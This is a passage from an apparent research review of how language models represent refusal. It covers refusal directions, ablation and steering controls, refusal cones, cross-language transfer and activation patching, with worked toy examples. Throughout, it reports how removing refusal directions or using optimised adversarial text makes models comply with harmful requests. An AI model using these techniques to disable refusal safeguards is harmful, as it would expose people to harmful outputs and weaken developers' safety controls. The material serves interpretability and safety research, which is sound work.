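Even the idea of switching on may be wrong. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that apparent backups are often counterweights that oppose the main signal all the time. They studied true-or-false judgements in four models, setting the main signal to several strengths $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 1$ the signal has its normal value, at 0 it carries no information about the answer, and at −1 it has the value for the opposite answer. Within this range, a downstream component's contribution to the right answer followed a straight line:

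$$E(\lambda) = \mathrm{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

A component with $\mathrm{own} = 0.5$ and $\gamma = -0.5$ contributes nothing in the normal model and 0.5 when the main signal is removed. If we measure it only before and after the removal, it looks like a backup that the removal activated, though the component itself has not changed. Of 81 components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. The straight line also predicted contributions at strengths not used to fit it.

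No one has shown that refusal features follow this law, and those in the refusal study had zero activation, which is a stricter condition than zero net contribution. Reducing the main features by a quarter, a half and three quarters would help distinguish a switch, which would respond suddenly, from a counterweight, which would respond gradually. In either case, a single test that removes a part completely can understate how much the model ordinarily relies on it.

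Removing one direction can work well even if refusal has backups, because a difference of means includes every copy of the harm signal that is active on the harmful prompts. With the third number added, the toy model's harmful chemistry state is (4, 1, 1), and its refusal direction is (0, 2, 2). Removing that direction sets both copies to zero. Removal would miss only a backup that is inactive in the normal model.

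Yu and colleagues found another form of redundancy. For each of three base models, they trained a mask to select a small set of units, which they call a refusal circuit. Each circuit contained less than 1% of the candidate units. The circuit refused every harmful query in a separate test set when run without the other candidates, and the model refused none without the circuit. But circuits from separate searches at the same training checkpoint of a Llama model had an overlap of only 0.26, so about a quarter of the units in either circuit were in both.

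Removing one of these alternative circuits was enough to end refusals, so the others did not act as backups. The search may explain this, since it rewarded circuits whose removal made the model comply. The perfect refusal rate does not show that the circuit detects harm, because a circuit that refused every request would also refuse every harmful one.

### When refusals fall for another reason

A model can stop refusing because the intervention damaged it or disturbed something else that refusals need. Even steering with an apparently unrelated aim can reduce refusals. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that steering a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model towards "self-awareness" raised its compliance with harmful requests from 4% to 42%. Across six models, the effect of steering towards various traits on the success of simple jailbreaks ranged from a 50-point decrease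 to a 57-point increase.

Part of the explanation may be that these steering vectors overlap with the refusal direction. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) cites earlier work in which the cosine similarity between the two predicted how much safety a model lost. But removing the refusal direction from the steering vector did not fully restore safety, so the overlap cannot be the whole explanation. A lower refusal rate shows that something needed for refusing has changed, but showing that the effect is specific to the tested direction requires comparing it with other directions.

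Researchers usually compare the effect of removing the refusal direction with that of removing random directions. In *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces*, removing as many as ten random directions left refusal rates exactly the same in Qwen models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. In the smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, removing random directions raised compliance from 22% to 45%, while removing the difference-of-means direction raised it to 80%. A researcher who had tested only the refusal direction on this model would have overestimated its specific effect.

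Removing a random direction is a weaker control than it looks, however, because it hardly changes the state. On average, a random direction accounts for $1/d$ of the squared length of a state with $d$ numbers. For a state with 4,096 numbers, removing one such direction moves the state by about 1/64, or 1.6%, of its length, and removing ten moves it by about 5%. Removing a refusal direction moves a harmful prompt's state much further. The average cosine of 0.283 that Huang and colleagues measured for the Llama reference model corresponds to a move of about 28%. So the random test rules out damage from small disturbances but not from one as large as removing the refusal direction.

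A fairer control would move each state just as far, but in a random direction. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) does this for whole blocks of a vision model, using disturbances that match the removal in size and position but are unrelated to what the block computed. Matching is easier for addition, since any random vector can be rescaled to the length of $\alpha r$. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), which studies how models represent whether an answer is correct, also removes any part of its random direction that overlaps with the direction under test. Where the intervention acts on features, random sets of features can serve as the control. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* uses both random feature sets and random vectors.

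### How far to push

Removal always sets a state's component along the direction to zero, but where zero lies relative to harmful and harmless prompts can vary. In the toy model, it lies midway between them.

If all four second numbers were 4 higher, harmful prompts would have 5 and harmless ones 3. A model that refuses when the second number is above 4 would then give the same replies as before, and the direction $r$ would also be the same.

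Ahmad and colleagues offer a way to express what a removal does in such cases. If a prompt's own value along the direction is $a$, its partner's value is $a'$ and the midpoint between them is $m$, then setting the value to $v$ amounts to a dose of

$$\lambda = \frac{2(v-m)}{a-a'}$$

For a harmful prompt in the original toy model, removal gives $\lambda = 0$. In the version with 5 and 3, it gives −4, far below the −1 of a harmless prompt. If the numbers were 4 lower than the originals, with −3 for harmful prompts, −5 for harmless ones and refusal above −4, removal would give +4 and the model would refuse everything. Researchers therefore need to know where the two groups lie relative to zero before they can interpret a removal. In Gemma 7B, the plots by Arditi and colleagues suggest a favourable case, in which removal brings harmful states closer to harmless ones and moves the harmless ones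 comparatively little.

Adding $r$ at several strengths is more informative than adding it at one. Adding $\alpha r$ makes the toy model refuse harmless prompts as soon as $\alpha$ exceeds 0.5, well within the natural gap between the groups. If a real model refused only at ten times that gap, the result would be weak evidence about its normal behaviour. *Why Steering Works* (2026) bases its account of steering on the assumption that larger pushes move states further from those that training produced, so later layers process them less reliably. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) therefore rescales one of its steering vectors to the distance between the model's own states for a correct and a shuffled version of the same prompt. Arditi and colleagues already used a strength of this kind in their addition experiments, because they added $r$ at full length,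 which is the gap between the two averages.

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that, under practical assumptions, even moderate steering has probability zero of producing a state that matches the one for some other prompt. A model has a limited vocabulary and accepts prompts of limited length, so prompts can produce only finitely many states in a continuous space. The proof covers difference-of-means directions. It also shows that if a vector is designed to produce a match at one token, the states almost surely diverge at the next. The researchers searched for matching prompts in three models and found none.

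An exact match is a very strict standard, since even the slightest disturbance of a state would fail it. The theorem doesn't establish how far a steered state lies from natural ones or whether later layers process it differently. But it does support the warning Mishra and colleagues draw from it, that successfully steering a model doesn't show that a prompt could produce the same behaviour. Adding a direction shows what it can do to the later layers, but not whether it does this when the model refuses an ordinary request.

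One response is to steer in ways that keep the model's states closer to those that occur naturally. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) fits a curved surface to a model's states and steers along it, whereas ordinary steering moves in a straight line that may leave the surface.

### Harmless and held-out prompts

Researchers add a refusal direction on harmless prompts to test whether it can cause refusal. They also remove it on harmless prompts to check whether the model still works. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* tests its direction by adding it on questions that the model answers and removing it on questions that the model refuses, in multiple-choice and open-ended form.

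Held-out prompts help catch a direction that works only on the examples that produced it. Suppose a researcher computes the toy model's direction from just two prompts, a harmful one about chemistry and a harmless one about computing. The direction is (8, 2), and topic accounts for 94% of its squared length. Removing it turns the harmful chemistry state into (0, 0), so the model answers and the experiment seems to have worked. But the harmful computing state becomes about (−0.47, 1.88), and the model still refuses. Testing only on new harmful chemistry prompts would miss this problem, so the held-out set has to include prompts whose topic doesn't predict whether they are harmful.

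Matching the harmful and harmless prompts by topic should avoid this confusion, but the resulting directions may not affect refusal. *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration* (2026) reports that directions from topic-matched prompts had no effect on refusal in a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model, whereas directions from unmatched prompts ended it. The two sets of directions nevertheless had fairly similar geometric scores. By the paper's own measure, the ineffective directions captured 60.2% of the variance related to refusal and the effective ones 68.9%.

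The paper's explanation is that matching cancels the difference in topic and leaves a direction too short to have an effect. But the length of $r$ drops out of the ablation formula above, so its length would matter only if a shorter direction were also noisier or if the edit depended on length. The two sets of directions also came from different extraction methods, so either the method or the choice of prompts could account for the result.

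### Harm pressure in Claude 3.5 Haiku

When an intervention is predicted to stop a model from doing something, the model may stop simply because the intervention damaged it. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, avoided much of this problem with an experiment in which the right intervention should improve the model's performance on its task.

The researchers, from the AI company Anthropic, tested its model Claude 3.5 Haiku on 129 two-option multiple-choice questions, and it answered all of them correctly. When they put a statement of harmful intent before each question, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about what guessing would give. They call this effect harm pressure. It is a way of withholding help that is related to refusal, but it differs from the usual kind because the model still picks an answer.

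In about 93% of cases, the model still registered the right answer, in that an internal feature that marks correct answers was more active on that option. Some attention heads normally pick out that option and carry its letter forward. An attention head weights each earlier token by comparing a "query" from the current token with a "key" from the earlier one. Under harm pressure, a feature on the query side combined with harm-detection features on the key side to lower the heads' attention to the correct answer. The researchers call the query feature "refuse and redirect", because in other text it is active where the model detects harm and offers an alternative.

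Suppressing this one feature restored accuracy to 93%, raising the number of correct answers from 62 to about 120. Suppressing it only in the queries of some middle-layer heads had the same result. General damage is unlikely to take a model from guessing to answering nearly every question correctly, so this is good evidence that the feature helps cause the withholding.

Suppressing the harm-detection feature on the correct answer did not consistently restore accuracy, but increasing it on the *wrong* answer raised accuracy to 81%, so the feature can affect the outcome. Goel and colleagues suggest that harm detection may be spread over more features and layers than refusal is, in which case suppressing one feature would leave the others active.

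These findings are preliminary, and the researchers ask readers to treat them like early experiments that a colleague might share at a lab meeting. The findings concern one model and one artificial task, and the researchers tested the feature on the same 129 questions they had used to identify it. They compared the interaction between the two features with 1,000 random pairs, but reported no random-feature control for the suppression itself.

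### One causal direction in a larger structure

A well-controlled experiment that removes or adds a direction can show that refusal depends on that direction. It does not show that refusal depends on the similarity structure, even if harmful and harmless prompts are separated along that direction, because the similarity structure includes all the differences among the prompts and the experiment tests only one of them.

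Removing the toy model's harm axis ends every refusal but, as calculated earlier, hardly changes the distances between states. Removing the topic axis leaves every reply the same but changes the distances substantially. The states become (0, 1), (0, −1), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the correlation between old and new distances is −0.47. Most of the similarity structure is therefore irrelevant to refusal, even though the harm axis, which is part of that structure, controls refusal completely.

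*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) finds that simple measures of how far apart two groups of states lie strongly predict how well steering works, across several model families and datasets. It notes that this is a correlation, and that the separations may be "merely geometric properties" with no direct role in the computation. A successful intervention on one direction gives no reason to think that the other separations in the same matrix cause refusal, since showing that would require intervening on them too.

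## Whether similar refusal directions have similar effects

Researchers have computed refusal directions from many kinds of request, in many languages and by several methods. The cosine between two directions measures how similar they are. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. If geometry revealed causal role, adding or removing nearly parallel directions would have similar effects, and perpendicular directions would have separate effects.

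### What a cosine of 0.5 predicts

The toy model shows what to expect when the later layers are very simple. We can give each of its states a third number, which is 0 for all four prompts and which the last step ignores, so the model still refuses whenever the second number is positive. The direction $u = (0, 0.5, 0.87)$ has length 1 and a cosine of 0.5 with the harm axis.

Each unit of push along $u$ raises the second number by only half a unit. A harmless prompt starts at −1, so the model refuses it once the push exceeds 2. A push along the harm axis has the same result once it exceeds 1, so $u$ is half as potent.

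If $u is removed instead, the harmful chemistry prompt changes from (4, 1, 0) to (4, 0.75, −0.43), and the model still refuses because only a quarter of the harm signal is gone. In general, if a direction has a cosine of $c$ with the axis that later layers read, adding it has $c$ times the full effect, while removing it takes away a share $c^2$ of the signal. (The rule for removal assumes that the prompt has a component along the direction only because of the harm signal.) A researcher can compensate for a low $c$ by adding more of the direction, but can't do the same with removal, which already takes out the prompt's whole component along it.

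Even perpendicular directions can have identical effects. The directions (0, 0.71, 0.71) and (0, 0.71, −0.71) are perpendicular, but each has a cosine of 0.71 with the harm axis, so both make the toy model refuse at the same strength. A direction's effect depends on how it aligns with the axis that the later layers use, which researchers usually don't know in a real model.

### Eleven categories of refusal

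*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* provides the broadest comparison. Its eleven categories include hate speech, help with crimes, requests beyond the model's abilities, requests that treat the model as a person, and requests too incomplete to answer. For each category, the researchers computed a difference of means from 32 harmless prompts and 32 that call for a refusal or another non-compliant reply.

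In Gemma-2-9B, the cosines between different categories' refusal directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were close to perpendicular. Sampling noise can't explain figures this low, because when the researchers estimated one category's direction repeatedly from separate samples, the average cosine between the estimates was 0.97 to 0.99.

They then added each direction while the model answered 200 test prompts, chosen so that the unmodified model would refuse half the harmful ones and half the harmless ones. They also removed each direction on a separate set of harmful prompts that the model normally refuses. The ranges below cover all eleven directions:

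| | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts refused after addition | 92–100% | 65–100% | 50–97% |
| Harmless prompts refused after addition | 93–100% | 70–100% | 47–100% |
| Refusals ended by removing one category's direction | 0–14% | 14–39% | 1–74% |
| Refusals ended by removing a mixed direction | 81% | 70% | 87% |

Adding almost any of the directions made the models refuse nearly everything. The main exception was the direction from incomplete requests in Qwen, which barely changed how often the model refused.

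Differences between directions would be hard to see at such high strengths, but they appear at lower ones. At strength 30 in Gemma, every direction led the model to refuse at least 91% of harmful prompts, but the share of harmless prompts it refused ranged from 38% to 82%. Much of this difference seems to be in potency. At strength 60, the direction from requests that treat the model as a person made it refuse 100% of harmful prompts and 66% of harmless ones. The direction from crime requests produced almost the same result, 98% and 66%, at strength 30. We would expect this if the two directions shared a component and the crime direction contained twice as much of it.

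At strength 10, Gemma refused only 20% to 29% of harmless prompts, although it should have refused 50% before any push towards refusal. The unmodified model's refusal rate is therefore uncertain, and it is safer to compare directions with each other at the same strength than with the unmodified model.

### Why removal gives a different answer

In Gemma, removing any one of the eleven directions ended at most 14% of refusals, but the researchers ended 81% by removing a single direction computed from a mixture of prompts from all the categories. If the eleven directions were interchangeable, removing any of them would end most refusals.

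These results could both arise if each category's direction combines a component shared by all the categories, which later layers use to refuse, with a component of its own. If these components are equally large and all perpendicular to one another, any two categories' directions have a cosine of 0.5, about what the researchers found. Each direction then has a cosine of 0.71 with the shared component, so removing one direction takes away half of the refusal signal, perhaps too little to change the reply. Averaging the eleven directions largely cancels their separate components. The average direction has a cosine of about 0.96 with the shared component, so removing that direction takes away 92% of the signal.

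The averaged direction would still have a cosine of 0.74 with every category's direction. So two directions can be fairly similar and still have very different effects when removed.

The researchers give a related explanation based on sparse-autoencoder features. At each of three layers, they listed the 1,000 features that best distinguished refused from answered prompts in each category, and found that 878 to 893 features appeared on all eleven lists. They regard these as a shared core and attribute differences in style to other features. The overlap may overstate how much the categories share, because only about a hundred features are active at any one token, and many of the 1,000 on each list may barely distinguish refused from answered prompts.

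According to the paper's text, removing the general safety direction makes safety refusals collapse but leaves many other refusals in place. The figures in its table are hard to reconcile with this. Safety-related prompts make up 65% of that test set, but removing the direction ended only 2% of refusals in Gemma, 13% in Qwen and 14% in Llama. Arditi and colleagues had ended most refusals of harmful prompts by removing one direction, but they chose it from many candidates by testing its effects.

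The researchers also computed a direction from harmless prompts alone, subtracting the average for prompts Gemma answered from the average for prompts it refused. Its cosine with the usual direction was only about 0.12, though both contrast refusals with answers. Repeated estimates of each direction agreed with cosines of 0.77 and 0.92, so if the two directions were identical, noise would lower their cosine only to about 0.84. The usual direction may therefore reflect the harmfulness of the prompts more than refusal itself.

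### Refusals for lack of knowledge and for safety

The low cosines between categories may also reflect differences in topic. Most of the eleven directions use the same pool of harmless prompts, so each of these directions includes the difference between its category's topic and everyday requests. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* avoids this problem by pairing every refused prompt with an answerable one on the same topic and in much the same words. Its prompts for knowledge-based refusals are about something fictional or unverifiable, and its prompts for safety-based refusals are about something real but sensitive.

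With topic controlled in this way, the two kinds of refusal have more similar directions. The cosine between them peaked at 0.70 to 0.79 in the six models, usually in the early to middle layers. The study also reports that 0.92 to 0.95 of each direction lies along their common axis, but this follows from the cosines and is not further evidence of similarity. Two directions of length 1 with a cosine of $\rho$ always extend $\sqrt{(1+\rho)/2}$ along the line midway between them, which is 0.92 for a cosine of 0.70 and 0.95 for a cosine of 0.79.

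The researchers next found that a probe trained on safety prompts worked better on knowledge prompts than the reverse, a difference that a cosine cannot show because it is symmetric. A probe trained to distinguish safety refusals from their matched controls was right 80% to 86% of the time on the knowledge prompts. A probe trained on the knowledge prompts was right only 58% to 63% of the time on the safety prompts, where guessing would give 50%. Yet the knowledge probe was the more accurate of the two on its own kind of prompt. It may rely on a cue, such as an unfamiliar name, that the safety prompts do not contain. The placement of each probe's threshold could also explain some of the gap.

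The researchers added each direction to the states for answerable prompts to see whether similar directions had similar effects. Refusals generally rose, most in Llama and least in Gemma. In Llama, both directions greatly increased refusals on both kinds of prompt, so the model's behaviour showed no obvious asymmetry to match the strong one between the probes.

They propose that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies the grounds. Their evidence is that the component specific to knowledge refusals stays near zero for most of the network and grows in the last layers. When they added this component on a matched pair of prompts, the replies gave more reasons related to missing information, while adding the safety component led to more talk of harm. But the gap between the probes appears from the early layers, so the model must represent some of the difference between the two kinds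 of request well before the last layers.

### Changing how a model refuses

Two directions may have the same effect on whether a model refuses but different effects on what it writes. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, researchers steered models with different directions on 25 harmful prompts per direction, and a judge model classified the reasons given in the refusals. When Gemma was steered with the direction derived from requests that treat it as a person, all of its refusals cited its own limitations. With the general safety direction, all of them cited harm, law or ethics. The difference was less clear in Llama, where the first direction also most often produced refusals on safety grounds.

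Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, measured this effect more closely in Gemma-2-9B. They use "register" to mean a refusal's vocabulary and framing. They fitted one linear classifier to separate harmful prompts from neutral ones, and another to separate questions about the model's own instructions from neutral ones. The two classifiers' directions had a cosine similarity of 0.25.

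Here, the two kinds of refusal had low similarity, and switching off the features associated with one had little or no effect on the other. Switching off the 250 sparse-autoencoder features most associated with harmful prompts lowered refusals of those prompts from 100% to 55%, but left refusals of questions about the model's instructions at 100%. Switching off the 250 features associated with questions about its instructions lowered refusals of those questions to 35%, and refusals of harmful prompts only to 95%. Switching off random features had no effect. However, the model usually did not start revealing its instructions, but mostly replaced formal refusals with softer deflections, which the phrase-based measure did not always count as refusals.

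Khindkar and Povarova then added the harm direction while the model responded to ten questions about its instructions. The model still refused, but its use of words and phrases such as "harmful" and "I cannot provide" rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per hundred tokens. With random directions of the same size, the rate was 1.1 to 2.2. When they instead added the direction for questions about instructions while the model responded to harmful prompts, its use of phrases such as "as an AI" rose from 0.2 to 2.8.

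They describe the first effect as about ten times as large as the second, and infer that the harm direction carries more information about vocabulary. In the published figures, the first rise is about three times as large as the second in absolute terms, but the second is larger as a multiple of its starting rate. The two word lists also differ in length and content, so the asymmetry is uncertain.

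The cosine of 0.25 is also not quite the right number to compare with these results, because it measures the similarity between the directions found by the classifiers, while the researchers added differences of means. For harm, the classifier's direction and the difference of means have a cosine of only 0.68. With ten prompts per category and 3,584 numbers in each state, many different classifiers could have separated the groups perfectly.

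### Refusal cones

The studies described so far computed directions from particular groups of prompts and then looked at the directions' effects. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) instead used the model's gradients to search for directions with chosen effects. These effects, for both removing and adding a direction, were much the same as those Arditi and colleagues had used to select among their candidates.

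They then looked for whole regions in which every direction works. For perpendicular directions $b_1, \dots, b_N$ of length 1, a refusal cone is the set

$$\mathcal{R}_N = \Big\{\sum_{i=1}^N \lambda_i b_i \ \Big|\ \lambda_i \ge 0\Big\} \setminus \{0\}$$

The cone contains each $b_i$ and every combination of them with non-negative weights. The cosine between two directions in a cone can be anything from 0 to 1. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, and tested each by removing 256 directions sampled from it. The worst directions became less effective as the number of dimensions rose, especially in smaller models.

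Adding a direction is a weak test here. If later layers read only a single axis through the middle of a five-dimensional cone, each of the five mutually perpendicular directions would have a cosine of 0.45 with that axis, so adding enough of any one would cause refusals. Removal is a stronger test because, by the rule for the toy model, removing one direction would take away only a fifth of the signal. Success with removal therefore suggests that later layers do something more complicated than read one axis.

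Removing a direction can also push every prompt the same way, as in the shifted toy models. A search that rewards the right outcome could find a direction for which this push happens to end refusals, even though the direction doesn't distinguish one prompt from another.

### How perpendicular directions affect each other

When a researcher removes one direction, a state's extent along any perpendicular direction stays the same at that layer. It may change at the next layer. Take a small network whose state has two numbers, $a$ and $b$. The next layer computes

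$$m = \max(0,\ a + b - 1)$$

and adds $m$ to both numbers. The network refuses if the second number then exceeds 1.5.

| Prompt and edit | State before the layer | State after it | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, no edit | (1, 1) | (2, 2) | Refuses |
| Harmful, first number removed | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | Answers |
| Harmful, second number removed | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | Answers |
| Harmless, no edit | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Answers |
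| Harmless, 1 added to the first number | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | Answers |

Removing the first number ends the refusal, even though the network's last step uses only the second, because $m$ is then zero and the second number stays at 1 instead of rising to 2. In a purely linear layer, the first number could also affect the second, but a given change would have the same effect on every prompt. Here, the effect of the first number depends on the second, because $m$ is positive only when their sum exceeds 1. Subtracting 1 from the first number changes the reply to the harmful prompt, but adding 1 to it doesn't change the reply to the harmless one.

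Wollschläger and colleagues found this kind of interference in real models. They searched for a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference-of-means direction and tracked how strongly each direction was present in the states for 128 harmful instructions. Removing either direction weakened the other in later layers.

They therefore propose a stricter condition than being perpendicular, which they call *representational independence*. Two directions $\lambda$ and $\mu$ satisfy it if, at every layer $l$ in the chosen set,

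$$\cos\big(x^{(l)}, \lambda\big) = \cos\big(\tilde x^{(l)}_{\mathrm{abl}(\mu)}, \lambda\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \cos\big(x^{(l)}, \mu\big) = \cos\big(\tilde x^{(l)}_{\mathrm{abl}(\lambda)}, \mu\big)$$

Here $x^{(l)}$ is the normal state at layer $l$, and $\tilde x^{(l)}_{\mathrm{abl}(\mu)}$ is the state after the researcher removes $\mu$ at that layer and all earlier ones. Removing either direction must leave the other as strongly present as before at every layer. The small network fails this test because removing its first number halves the second.

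A search that penalized violations of this condition still found several refusal directions in each model. Each new direction was less effective than the last, but still clearly more effective than a random one. In a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, removing several of these directions together stopped more refusals than removing one, and removing four or more stopped more than removing the difference-of-means direction. Removing difference-of-means directions from several layers together did not produce a similar gain.

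Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that multiple independent mechanisms produce refusals, which is a stronger claim than representational independence supports. Representational independence concerns how directions affect each other's presence in the states, not whether later layers combine them. Suppose the small network has no $m$ and refuses whenever $a + b$ exceeds 0.5. Removing $a$ then has no effect on $b$, and a refusal that survives the removal of either number alone ends when both are removed. The two directions are as independent as the experiment requires, but the network still adds them and compares the sum with a single threshold.

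It is also unclear how much the model relies on these directions in ordinary use. Wollschläger and colleagues showed that adding adversarial text to harmful prompts could weaken one of the directions, and the model then complied 36% of the time. But they had optimised the text for compliance as well as for weakening the direction, so the text may have caused compliance in some other way.

### Directions from different languages

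Translation is a good way to test whether nearly parallel refusal directions have similar effects, because it keeps the request the same. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* uses the same harmful and harmless prompts in 14 languages. The refusal directions for these languages are nearly parallel and largely interchangeable. Removing the English, German, Chinese or Thai direction made the models comply with most harmful requests in the other languages. For the three non-English directions, compliance was usually around 90% or more. Adding a direction from one language reduced compliance to near zero in most of the others.

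The exception was Yoruba, in which the models already complied with 57% to 83% of harmful requests. In Gemma, adding the English direction lowered compliance to 0% in most other languages, but only from 58% to 28% in Yoruba.

The paper suggests that models are vulnerable in some languages because their states do not separate harmful from harmless prompts clearly enough. Its measure of separation gives this idea mixed support. Llama separated the prompts better in Yoruba (0.32) than in German (0.22), yet it complied with 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German. Qwen's separation was also better in Yoruba, contrary to the paper's explanation. Only Gemma separated the prompts less well in Yoruba than in German.

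*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* extends the test to Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. At layer 30, the layer from which the English direction came, only the Belarusian direction was close to parallel with it. The table shows the model's compliance with harmful requests after the removal of each language's direction:

| Direction removed | Relation to English at layer 30 | English requests | Belarusian requests | Bashkir requests | Tajik requests |
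|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4.9% | 24.7% | 87.9% | 92.0% |
| English | Identical | 99.8% | 99.8% | 97.7% | 99.1% |
| Belarusian | Closely aligned | 93.2% | 95.5% | 89.5% | 96.5% |
| Bashkir | Cosine −0.01 | 5.9% | 43.9% | 72.2% | 84.6% |
| Tajik | Nearly perpendicular | 33.2% | 71.9% | 88.6% | 92.0% |

Raw compliance is misleading for Bashkir and Tajik, because the model refused so little to begin with. The study therefore calculates what share of the remaining refusals each removal ended:

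$$\Delta = \frac{c_{\text{after}} - c_{\text{before}}}{1 - c_{\text{before}}}$$

On this measure, the English direction ended 81% of refusals in Bashkir, but the Bashkir direction ended only 1% of refusals in English. Cosine similarity is symmetric, so the value of −0.01 between the two directions cannot represent this difference.

The study concludes that the Bashkir and Tajik directions fail to control refusal reliably in any language tested, which is too sweeping for Tajik. By the formula above, removing the Tajik direction ended 30% of refusals in English and 63% in Belarusian, even though it is nearly perpendicular to the English direction. Removing the Bashkir direction lowered compliance in Bashkir itself, from 88% to 72%. This could happen if zero lies on the refusing side of the states for Bashkir prompts, as in the shifted toy model whose harmful states lay below zero, but the compliance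 figures alone cannot confirm it.

Near-parallel directions did not always have the same effect. Removing the Belarusian direction ended 13% of refusals in Bashkir, while removing the English direction ended 81%. The sample is small, since the model had refused only about 70 of 572 Bashkir requests, but the 95% confidence intervals for the two compliance rates do not overlap.

### Whether the choice of layer explains the failures

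A direction computed at one layer may miss a signal that is clearer at another. When the researcher compared the languages across the whole network, Bashkir's alignment with English peaked at around layers 35 to 40, and Tajik's at around layers 20 to 25. The near-zero cosines at layer 30 therefore do not show that Bashkir and Tajik lack a refusal signal resembling the English one.

This helps explain why the English direction worked so well in Bashkir. Researchers remove a direction at every layer, including those where the Bashkir states line up with it. The Bashkir direction from layer 30 may be a poor version of a signal that forms later. To test this, researchers could recompute the Bashkir direction at layers 35 to 40, remove it in both languages and see whether the transfer improves. Without this test, the explanation remains a plausible guess, because alignment at those layers is only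 a similarity.

Layer choice may not fully explain the low cosine. Harmful and harmless prompts were barely separated in Bashkir, with a score of 0.05 compared with 0.36 for English, and a difference between two overlapping groups is noisy. The original method also discards harmful prompts that the model does not seem inclined to refuse. This may leave few usable examples in a language where the model refuses about one in eight. Repeating the estimate on separate samples, as was done for the eleven refusal categories, would show how much of the low cosine is due to noise.

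The translations could be at fault too. They came from an automatic system, and the researcher was least confident in her checks of the Bashkir ones. If a request is badly translated, the model may have no clear representation of harm at any layer.

### How far a cosine predicts an effect

Let $\theta$ be the angle between one refusal direction and the axis that later layers read, and let $\phi$ be the angle between that direction and a second one. The second direction's angle to the axis can be anything from $|\theta - \phi|$ to $\theta + \phi$. If the first direction matches the axis exactly, the cosine between the two directions perfectly predicts the second one's effect. If $\theta$ is 45°, a second direction with a cosine of 0.9 to the first could have a cosine with the axis anywhere from 0.33 to 0.94, so removing it would take away between 11% and 89% of the signal. These limits need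 not hold if the later layers are nonlinear.

In practice, a high cosine has been a fairly good sign of a similar effect, as most of the transfers between languages show, though the Belarusian direction was weak in Bashkir. A low cosine is much less informative. When researchers add directions, a low cosine tends to overstate how much their effects differ, because a strong enough push along a small shared component can cause a refusal. When they remove directions, a moderate cosine can overstate how similar the effects are, because directions that look fairly similar may remove very different amounts of the signal. Wollschläger and colleagues found perpendicular directions with similar effects, which shows that this combination is possible but not how common it is, because their search selected directions for their effects.

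Splitting a direction into two parts and testing each would be more informative than measuring another cosine similarity. A researcher could take the part that it shares with a second direction and the part that is perpendicular to that direction, then test each at the same strength. If only the shared part changed whether the model refuses, the two directions would probably owe their effect on refusal to the same thing, even if the angle between them were large. Khindkar and Povarova leave a version of this experiment, using the perpendicular part of their harm direction, to future work.

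## Swapping internal states between prompts

Swapping replaces part of a model's internal state on one prompt with the value the same model computed on another. Researchers call this an interchange intervention or activation patching. They don't have to choose a strength, as they do when adding a direction, or assume that zero is a sensible value, as they do when removing one. The attention-head experiments described earlier used swapping to score heads one at a time, but it works on any part of a hidden state.

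### Copying part of one run into another

The researcher picks two prompts, a *base* and a *source*. She runs the model on the source and saves some part of its internal state, such as the output of one attention head, the whole state at one layer, or the state's extent along one direction. She then runs the model on the base, overwrites the same part with the saved value, and lets the later layers finish the computation. For a direction $v$ of length 1, the new state is

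$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + \left(v^{\mathsf T}h_{\text{source}} - v^{\mathsf T}h_{\text{base}}\right)v$$

Finally, she compares the reply with what her hypothesis predicts. Suppose the hypothesis is that the toy model refuses whenever its second number is positive, whatever the topic. Copying the first number should then change nothing, and copying the second should give the base the source's reply. Two exchanges test this:

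| Exchange | New states | Replies | Correlation of old and new distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| First number, between the two harmful prompts | Chemistry (−4, 1), computing (4, 1) | The model still refuses both | −0.56 |
| Second number, between the two chemistry prompts | Harmful (4, −1), harmless (4, 1) | The model answers the harmful prompt and refuses the harmless one | 0.998 |

Both predictions hold. Swapping the first number, which dominates the similarity structure, rearranges the distances without changing either reply, while swapping the second number reverses both replies and barely changes the distances.

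The second exchange is a weak test of which number the model uses, because the two chemistry prompts have the same first number. Exchanging the second number therefore exchanges their whole states, and the replies had to swap whichever number the model was using. Copying the second number from the harmless *computing* prompt is more informative, because that prompt differs from the harmful chemistry prompt in both numbers and only the second is copied. The harmful chemistry state again becomes (4, −1), and the model answers. Similarly, copying a real model's whole state at every token position of a layer must produce the source prompt's reply, so it doesn't show which part of the state matters.

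### Natural values in unnatural mixtures

A swapped-in value is natural in the sense that the model produced it. In the shifted toy model, the second number is 5 for harmful prompts and 3 for harmless ones. Removal sets a harmful prompt's number to 0, which no prompt produces, whereas a swap with a harmless prompt sets it to 3. In the terms of Ahmad and colleagues, swapping with a matched partner always gives a dose of −1, wherever zero lies.

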